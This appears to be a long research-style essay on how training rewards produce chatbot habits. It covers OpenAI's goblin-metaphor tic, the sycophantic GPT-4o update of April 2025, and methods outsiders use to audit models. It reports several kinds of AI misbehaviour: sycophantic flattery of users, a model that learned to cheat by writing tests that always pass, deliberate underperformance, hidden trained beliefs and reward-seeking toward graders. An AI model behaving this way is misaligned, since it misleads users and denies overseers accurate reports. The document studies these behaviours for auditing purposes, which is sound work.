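The reward audit compared outputs that the model happened to produce for the same task. This removes differences between tasks, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so a reward for playfulness alone would score it higher. OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors, which would mean training selected for those metaphors. But it also describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded examples happen to contain the tic, which would make the tic a by-product.

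Controlled rewriting could settle this. An auditor could take a sentence about "a little goblin in your spreadsheet", replace the goblin with a runaway sock, and score both versions. If the goblin scored higher than equally playful alternatives, the reward favored creature words themselves. OpenAI could run this test easily because it changes only a word or two.

OpenAI has also not published a removal test, which would compare a model trained with the reward to a matching one trained without it. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but this is weak evidence about training. Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of all mentions, so the total would have fallen by about two-thirds if its users had started getting ordinary responses from the same model. OpenAI later removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature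 words, so a later decline in goblins wouldn't show which change had caused it.

OpenAI's text also omits absolute rates and gives only relative changes. Suppose "goblin" appears in one in 1,000 samples with the Nerdy prompt and one in 100,000 without it, and both rates then rise tenfold. The first rate has gained 0.9 percentage points and the second only 0.009. Growth "by nearly the same relative proportion" could therefore mean that the habit was spreading everywhere or that it was barely visible outside Nerdy.

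The training measurements also don't match the chart of live use well, where growth ranged from 40-fold under Nerdy to none under Professional. The two sets of figures needn't match, since the chart compares two released models whose users may have asked for different things, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation. The habit may have transferred more easily to other playful personalities. Or the rewards for Quirky and Cynical may also have favored creature words, in which case some of the goblins under those personalities were rewarded directly. OpenAI doesn't report how those rewards scored creature words.

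People outside OpenAI had even less evidence. Shortly before the company published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried several short prompts on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In 50 replies about fantasy and adventure, with no system prompt, the models mentioned goblins twice. The piece took this as evidence against the theory that human feedback in training had caused the habit, but then added a link to OpenAI's account and conceded that the theory seemed to be right. The tests measured how readily a model mentions goblins when asked for a word or about a topic, but the habit was using goblins as metaphors in answers about other things.

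### Selected for and accidental at once

Under the Nerdy prompt, outputs with creature words earned higher rewards, and those words became more common. This is good evidence for selection of the trait. Selection for the trait, meaning that the creature words themselves raised the rewards, is likely but unproved, because nobody has published scores for controlled rewrites that change only those words.

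The evidence that nobody wanted goblins is mostly OpenAI's own account. That account is easy to believe because a fixation on goblins has no obvious commercial value, and the company later told Codex not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI did want playfulness, however. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means while the model optimizes for it in a very narrow way that the company never intended.

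So nobody chose the goblins under Nerdy, but a reward still reinforced them. *The goblins are the paperclips* compares the case to a thought experiment about a machine built to maximize paperclips. The essay argues that this requires no strategy or intent, only a reward and parameters shared across all conditions. That seems right, although the essay treats the spread beyond Nerdy as more firmly established than it is.

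Outside the Nerdy condition, "accidental" fits better. If OpenAI is right that the reward never applied there, the goblins in those conversations came from transfer, and nothing in those conditions needed to favor them. But a reward still caused them, and they would presumably have been rarer without it. An auditor who recorded them simply as an accident would leave out that cause, which is the most useful fact about them.

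None of this shows that a product metric reinforced the behavior. OpenAI names no metric and doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward. Riedl said the likely cause was user feedback, and the blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a couple of human raters liked goblins. Either could be true, but OpenAI mentions neither users' ratings nor raters' tastes. To find out whether a metric was involved, an auditor would need the design of the reward, the data behind it, and any A/B tests the company used in deciding to launch the personality.

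### The case that many traits are by-products

Skeptics can accept that a reward favored goblins and still doubt that rewards explain most of a chatbot's habits. They argue that training changes many behaviors at once, so anyone who looks for a reward behind each one will invent purposes for side effects. The goblins that appeared outside Nerdy support this argument, but a sycophancy experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides much better measurements.

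The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief. The training did not reward agreement or use user ratings.

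Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the problem. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

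This is strong evidence that a company can make its chatbot more sycophantic without rewarding sycophancy. It is less clear how much the sycophancy differed from the behavior being trained. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, so they trained the models to use it, and affirming a false belief is similar to validating someone. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found a side effect less related to the training in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Models that they fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code, such as generating claims that humans should be enslaved.

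The skeptics are right that an auditor should treat transfer as a serious rival explanation. But these experiments show only that training can cause transfer, and they don't establish whether it did so in a particular chatbot.

### Telling a direct reward from transfer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the goblin habit on a small scale in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers containing "goblin", always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model then mentioned goblins in 56 percent of its answers with that prompt and in 39 percent with other prompts. In a second version, they added a penalty for changing how the model responds when it has no system prompt. The rate was then 61 percent with the training prompt but only 4.5 percent with other prompts. So a developer can largely keep a habit from spreading to other prompts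 without removing it under the prompt used in training.

The training prompt and what the model had learned before also affected how far the habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 62 points between it and the others. Across three prompts, the average gap was 63.5 points for a fresh model but 4.8 for one that had already learned to say "goblin" without a system prompt. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop. A habit of mentioning goblins that was rewarded under one personality might spread little at first, and much more once it had entered the general training data.

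The goblin models learned by imitation, whereas the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test that always passed. The model was trained under a single system prompt, but it cheated in 42 to 55 percent of its answers under all four prompts they tried, including one that forbade cheating. In this experiment, the penalty almost eliminated cheating even under the training prompt, so it prevented the habit from forming instead of confining it to that prompt.

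For goblins outside Nerdy, there are three main explanations, and OpenAI could separate them with tests that give different results:

| Test | Another reward favored goblins there | The habit transferred from Nerdy training | Reused outputs taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score controlled rewrites with every reward used outside Nerdy | Goblins score higher | No difference | No difference |
| Retrain on the same data without the Nerdy reward | Goblins still increase | The increase stops | Goblins are already common after supervised fine-tuning |
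| Retrain with the Nerdy reward on data without creature words | Goblins still increase | Goblins still increase | Goblins mostly disappear |

More than one explanation may be true, so the company should also retrain with both changes together. It should repeat each run with several seeds. The filtering test wouldn't reveal the habit's origin if the filtering were so thorough that the model never produced the word, because no reward could then reinforce it and the habit would disappear in any case.

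The same tests would work for flattery. Suppose a company uses thumbs-up ratings as a reward only in a companionship feature, and its chatbot then starts praising people's tax returns. If retraining without that reward ends the praise in both places, and none of the rewards used for tax questions favors it, then the metric caused the flattery about taxes, which transferred from the companionship feature. Measuring flattery would take more work than measuring mentions of goblins did. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that a shift in how a model frames its answers is much easier to miss than a single noun, which anyone can search for.

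## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what the public evidence shows

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update is the company's best-known case of sycophancy. OpenAI published how often a reward favored the habit in the goblin case, but it has given no such figure for this update. It explained what happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Much of the other public evidence comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

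### How HH reached users

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. According to four employees who spoke to the *Times*, users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

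The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On April 28 it began restoring GG, the version from late March, and the rollback took about a day.

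### The launch decision

OpenAI's reason for launching HH is the best-documented part of the story. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its testers' impressions, when its other results were good. It launched because the users who tried the model had responded well, and it later called this "the wrong call". A company has little reason to invent such an admission, and this one matches what the employees said.

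The evidence about return visits is a little weaker. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't give HH's results. The claim that HH brought people back more often therefore comes from the four employees, and nobody has published the size of the effect.

The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the team never raised the problem in the formal review. The channel's dated messages would help establish what OpenAI knew, because they would show how specific the warning was and who read it.

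It is harder to say whether the launch decision made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI hasn't published how much the losing candidates flattered users, and HH might have won because it was better at coding or remembered more about its users. The public evidence establishes that OpenAI used a metric to select a candidate that flattered users, but it doesn't establish that flattery raised its score on that metric.

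The A/B test was also a poor check on the new training because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were among both HH's rewards and the results that OpenAI looked at in its A/B tests. A model trained to please users who click those buttons should do well on that measure, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, which might have revealed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

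### Did the thumbs-up reward reinforce flattery?

OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an "additional reward signal" in training this update. Its first statement had described teaching models with this feedback as part of its normal method, so it isn't clear exactly what was new. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

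OpenAI is much more cautious about what the signal did. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift. It offered this as an early assessment, four days after its teams first met to investigate. Sodhi and colleagues later compared ordinary users' preferences with experts', and their results make the claim more believable, but they didn't examine the reward that trained HH.

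The reporting is firmer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) likewise reported, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that a shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. An auditor shouldn't count these reports as independent confirmations of OpenAI's account, because all three may go back to the same internal inquiry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also don't explain how the teams reached their conclusion. The teams might have retrained the model without the signal, or they might have picked the most suspicious item from a list of changes.

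Neither of OpenAI's statements includes the weight of the thumbs-up signal, the results of a reward probe or a removal test, or a measurement of how much more HH flattered people than GG did. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is much stronger evidence on this point because Han and colleagues published the weights and the results.

OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is separate from the claim that users' ratings rewarded flattery, and either could be true without the other.

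Suppose the primary signal has 60 percent of the total weight and takes 0.5 points off a response for flattery, while the other signals have 40 percent and add 0.5 points. The total effect of flattery is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5, or −0.10. The company now adds a thumbs-up signal with 30 percent of the weight, and this signal is completely indifferent to flattery. The result depends on which signals give up weight to make room for it:

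| Where the new signal's weight comes from | Effect of flattery if thumbs-ups ignore it | Effect if thumbs-ups add 0.8 points for it |
|---|---|---|
| All the old signals, in proportion | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| The primary signal only | +0.05 | +0.29 |

In the top left cell, training still discourages flattery on balance, but less than before, so the new model could easily flatter more than the old one. In the bottom left cell, training now rewards flattery, but only because the other old signals favor it and the primary signal has lost half its weight. The thumbs-up signal caused the change in both cases, but an auditor who tested that signal alone would find nothing wrong with it.

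If users' ratings only diluted OpenAI's primary signal, the company could keep the ratings and restore that signal's weight. But if the ratings favored flattery, it would have to correct them or keep their weight small.

### The trouble with GG

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, also seems to have been sycophantic, which is the main reason to doubt that the new reward explains all of the sycophancy. After the incident, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had kept GG partly to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

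If OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward only in the April update, that reward can't have caused GG's sycophancy and at most made an existing tendency worse. The warning signs go back at least to March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

User feedback may still have contributed to GG's sycophancy. According to To Vima, people involved in training told the *Journal* that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. Those choices could have favored flattery well before anyone added a thumbs-up reward. GG's sycophancy is therefore evidence against blaming one new signal, but it may also be evidence that user feedback had favored flattery for longer, which an investigation limited to the April changes would miss.

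GG might also have become sycophantic without any feedback from users, as Olmo 3 did.

Other parts of the April update may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher data. It wrote that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A chatbot that remembers a user's opinions can agree with them in later conversations. OpenAI had also adjusted the default personality to make it feel more intuitive, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with warmth shows that changing a model's manner can make it more sycophantic. OpenAI suggested that each change may have contributed and that the combination caused the problem.

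### Why the rollback doesn't settle it

The worst of the flattery stopped when OpenAI withdrew HH. But the company removed everything that distinguished HH from GG at once, including the new reward, the new data, the other adjustments and any effect of the random seed. It had also changed the system prompt the night before. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but it can't identify the cause because it wasn't a removal test of any single component.

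A proper test needs at least two more models, one with the new reward but none of the other changes and one with the other changes but not the reward. Suppose OpenAI trained them and measured flattery on a fixed set of prompts:

| | Without the other April changes | With the other April changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs-up reward | 20% (GG) | 24% |
| With the thumbs-up reward | 26% | 40% (HH) |

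The rollback compares only GG with HH, which scores 20 points higher on flattery. The other two models show how the reward and the other changes interact. Adding the reward to GG raises flattery by 6 points, but removing it from HH lowers flattery by 16. Removing the other changes from HH lowers it by 14, so the two removals together seem to account for 30 points, although the total rise is only 20.

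The arithmetic is correct. When two changes strengthen each other, part of the rise happens only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates that part. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the real figures would follow this pattern, and there would be no single answer to what percentage of the flattery came from users' ratings. An auditor could still say how much lower the rate of flattery would have been without those ratings.

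### Usefulness, or a hook

OpenAI doesn't deny that it tracks return visits. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to return to, and the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". This position is partly reasonable, because people do go back to a tool that works, and a company that ignored return visits might never notice that its product had become worse.

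Critics reply that people also return to things that are bad for them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested an OpenAI model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable.

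OpenAI's own research gives the critics some support. OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more. But it does mean that OpenAI can't treat a rise in use as proof that users benefit. HH's higher daily return rate is equally consistent with both sides' views.

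OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" in its first statement and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery. But HH did better on daily return as well as on immediate preference, so a somewhat longer-term metric would not have revealed the problem. Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, more than 20,000 people signed petitions, presumably most of them for reasons other than its coding ability.

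OpenAI continued to use usage data to guide its decisions after the incident. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some of them found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. These messages are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted in late 2025 and of a risk that the behavior could return, but they can't show how a reward affected the model in April.

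They also do not show that anyone wanted flattery. Fortune reported that under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-4o was not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time. A public rule is easy to write, so it proves little alone, but the objections from the Model Behavior team suggest that at least some staff took it seriously. The company wanted people to like the model and come back to it, and it accepted HH on that basis.

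### What the lawsuits have added

Lawsuits could bring out the missing evidence. Tech Justice Law reports that a case it helped bring joined similar suits in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court on February 3, 2026. To Vima puts the number of suits at 13. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more on October 14 and expected them to join the proceeding too.

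The plaintiffs make the strong version of the claim. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement", and the group's complaint over the death of Alice Carrier alleges that OpenAI designed the model to keep users hooked through sycophantic conversations. In support, the Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission, as Florida's complaint does. That quotation adds no new evidence about the cause.

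State officials have asked for more useful material. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena New York's attorney general served in June 2026 came from a coalition of attorneys general from 42 states and also demanded records on sycophancy. As of early December, neither the subpoena nor the lawsuits seem to have made public any signal weight, reward probe or removal test for GPT-4o.

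Even complete records on HH would give the plaintiffs only part of the evidence they need. HH was available for about four days, so anyone who talked to GPT-4o for months spent most of that time with other versions. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and it described GG as the default that users returned to after the rollback. For most injuries, the history of GG and its predecessors probably matters more than the history of HH.

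### A graded verdict

The evidence supports some claims about the April update much better than others:

| Claim | Verdict | Record most likely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched HH because users responded well, despite testers' doubts | Established | The launch review, if it gives other reasons |
| HH was more sycophantic than GG | Established, but nobody has published by how much | Both models' replies to the same prompts |
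| The thumbs-up reward made HH more sycophantic | Probable | Models trained with and without it, using several seeds |
| The thumbs-up reward favored flattery itself | More likely than not | That reward's scores for controlled rewrites |
| Choosing HH over the other candidates increased flattery | Unknown | The losing candidates' replies to the same prompts |
| Users' choices between answers made GG sycophantic | Plausible | GG's reward weights and preference data |
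| OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people | Little public support | Messages among the people who set the weights |

OpenAI may already have the model that would best help settle the two middling claims about the reward. The company wrote that engineers often test adjustments separately before combining them into an update, and that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. So it probably once had a version of GPT-4o with the thumbs-up reward and few or none of the other changes. If OpenAI kept that version and the one it started from, it could run a sycophancy test on both in hours.

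## What can be shown without the company's records

Only OpenAI could run that comparison. People outside a company can study only the models it makes available, and they disagree about how much a model can teach them about why its developer trained it as it did. Some researchers have shown that training can leave marks inside a model that an outsider can read without seeing the training data, but some of them warn that these marks are clear mainly in models built for experiments. It is also doubtful that any mark could show where a reward came from.

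What an outsider can show depends on their access to the model. Most people can only send prompts to a chatbot and read the replies, though sometimes they can compare two versions side by side. A few developers publish a model's weights (its parameters), which lets anyone examine its internal workings.

### Before and after an update

An auditor with access only to the public chatbot or its API can compare the model's behavior before and after a dated update. She writes a fixed set of prompts, such as business plans of varying quality, sends them every day and records what share of the replies are flattering. If that share stays near 20 percent for two weeks, jumps to 35 percent on the day of an update and stays there, the update is the likely cause.

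*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a more general test. A program repeatedly sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts and calculates a distance between the earlier and later distributions of replies, which is zero only if the two match. The test can detect a change even if nobody was counting a specific behavior, such as flattery.

Testing has to start before the update. Anyone who started testing GPT-4o when users complained about it in April 2025 had no replies from before the update to compare with the new ones.

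A second change at about the same time can mislead the auditor. For example, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt just before the GPT-4o rollback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had told the model to "match the user's vibe" in the old prompt, and told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one. OpenAI later said that the old phrase wasn't the cause of the sycophancy, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer, but an auditor comparing the two prompts could naturally have blamed it.

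Companies also make changes without announcing them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that a company can revise its system prompt, its safety filters or the routing that determines which model answers a request, without changing any model's weights or public name. None of the nine API providers they examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one described in the company's safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside tests.

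Tools that identify the model behind an API don't fully solve this. One can tell 42 versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy using eight prompts, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that detecting a swap between two models is a different task from detecting drift within one named version.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how model behavior drifts over time. Facchini asked models from five companies whether to invest in startups, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, one of the models was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An auditor who finds a shift that small around an announced update should check how much the model's behavior drifts at other times.

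### Comparing companies

Differences between companies' chatbots are even harder to explain. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It said there might be ways to explore that in a philosophical sense, while xAI's Grok told her bluntly that she wasn't. One question can't establish a difference in rates. Asking a thousand could, but it wouldn't explain the difference, because the two companies use different pretraining text, annotators, system prompts and rewards.

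Combining this comparison with the one over time helps. Suppose company A announces that it has started training on thumbs-ups, and its chatbot's rate of flattery rises from 20 to 32 percent. Over the same months, company B makes no such change, and its chatbot's rate rises from 22 to 26 percent. Subtracting B's rise from A's leaves 8 points. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both companies equally, but it assumes that A's chatbot would otherwise have changed as much as B's. Something else in A's release could also have caused the difference. And companies rarely announce such changes. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its thumbs-up reward only after it had withdrawn the update that used it.

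There are also too few companies for reliable statistics, and those that train on users' ratings may differ from the rest in other ways, such as selling to consumers instead of businesses.

Finding the same trait in every company's chatbot is a clue to its origin. In all 16 of Facchini's tests of individual models, founders from elite universities received more money. A quirk in one company's reward can't explain a bias that widespread, but similar training data might. This argument is weaker for flattery, because rival companies may all be training on users' ratings.

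### The audit of Twitter's feed

Outsiders have had more success with social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranked feed in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers also collected a chronological feed of the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, which showed roughly what that user had chosen to see before any ranking. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

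| What users reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| The user's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

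If ratings of anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But users were less keen on the political tweets it selected, so the algorithm wasn't just giving people what they would have chosen on reflection.

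Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and other audits have found similar results. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users after Twitter became X and traced the feed's mismatch with users' values to engagement.

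But the evidence linking the anger to a metric came partly from Twitter, which had disclosed that its algorithm scored tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Without this disclosure, the auditors would have known that the ranked feed was angrier but not what the algorithm was ranking for. The audit also doesn't show that the algorithm favored angry tweets because they were angry, since they may have ranked highly because they were topical or came from popular accounts.

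An outside auditor of a chatbot has no equivalent of the chronological feed. Ranking selects from tweets that people have already written, so an outsider can view the tweets without it. Training on thumbs-ups changes the model that writes the replies, and ChatGPT has no setting that undoes that change. The closest equivalent is a removal test, which only the company can run.

### Comparing two released versions

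When a company offers an old and a new version of a model at the same time, an auditor can give both the same prompts and look for differences without guessing in advance what they will be. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real users in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. For each prompt, a language model described how the two replies differed. A program grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "one version uses more tables". An AI judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

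Each hypothesis has a frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the judge sees a difference, and an accuracy, which is the share of those differences that match the prediction. If the judge sees a difference in the use of tables on 60 of the 500 prompts, and the predicted version uses more tables in 54 of those 60, the frequency is 12 percent and the accuracy is 90 percent. A rare difference can still be reliable. When Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4 percent but an accuracy of 100 percent.

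A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed undocumented differences. For instance, the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

This simple method did about as well as one that uses a sparse autoencoder to break replies down into features. Both methods use only the replies, because the autoencoder is part of a separate model that processes them. So an auditor who has only replies loses little by using the simpler method, but the result doesn't mean that access to the audited model's weights is useless.

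Both methods failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both correctly identified its replies as shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its replies to their prompts. The methods could easily miss sycophancy in the same way, because few ordinary prompts contain a false claim or an objection to a correct answer. An auditor who suspects sycophancy should add prompts that invite it.

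### Looking inside open models

When developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training, outsiders can find out roughly when a trait appeared. If outsiders have only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, they can try to work out what the model learned during fine-tuning.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and average the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translate this difference into words. Adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes makes the output resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, when they did this to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

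They tested the method on 33 models with planted knowledge or habits. An AI agent that had the method's results and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without the results, the agent identified it for 39 percent, even with fifty questions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way of comparing activations that performed as well on ten such models.

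Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need less access. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The researchers run both models on the same ordinary text and calculate, for each token *v*,

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where *x* is the text so far and ℓ is the logit. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then they count how many lists each token is on. They suggest using 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token that landed on lists at random would be on about 23 of them. A token that is on thousands of lists is a clue to what the model learned.

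They tried this on a large Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The method turned up words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate". The most common word was "AI". By comparison, some teams in an earlier contest failed to uncover such beliefs after tens of hours of work. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without it might not be able to tell which beliefs "population" or "decimal" relate to.

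In another contest, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

The best evidence for doubting these methods is Minder and colleagues' own finding that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. They suspect the traces come from training on a single narrow subject. If every example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. Diff Mining was less affected by this kind of dilution.

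Training on thumbs-ups covers whatever users talk about, so it is much more like ordinary chat training than training on a narrow topic such as cake. Flattery also uses common words such as "great", which are harder to interpret than "chocolate". The model with 52 beliefs learned them from documents that described them, whereas a thumbs-up reward gives a model no text about thumbs-ups to learn from.

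### Why a trace can't identify the metric

No test of a model, even a perfect reading of its weights, can always show whether the company trained it on a product metric. Suppose users and paid annotators would choose the same reply from every pair. If one company trained on the users' choices (a product metric) and another on the annotators', with the same data, settings and random seed, the two models would be identical.

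Real users and annotators make different choices, and this may leave clues in a model's behavior. For example, Meta's assistant said goodbye more often after the company rewarded it for receiving hearts from users. An outsider who noticed another chatbot saying goodbye at odd moments might suspect a similar reward, but would know to look for this only because Meta published its experiment. The chatbot could also have learned to say goodbye from example responses.

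A launch decision leaves no trace in the model, because the chosen candidate's weights are the same whether the company picked it for having the highest return rate or at random. An outsider can still find out which trait changed and in which update, and so make a much more specific request for records.

### What a model pursues now

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, have developed a related test, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). It measures whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe graders who reward a certain style of code and company leaders who prefer the opposite style, while the second copy's documents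 reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses the style 70 percent of the time and the second 25 percent, the "grader gap" is 45 points.

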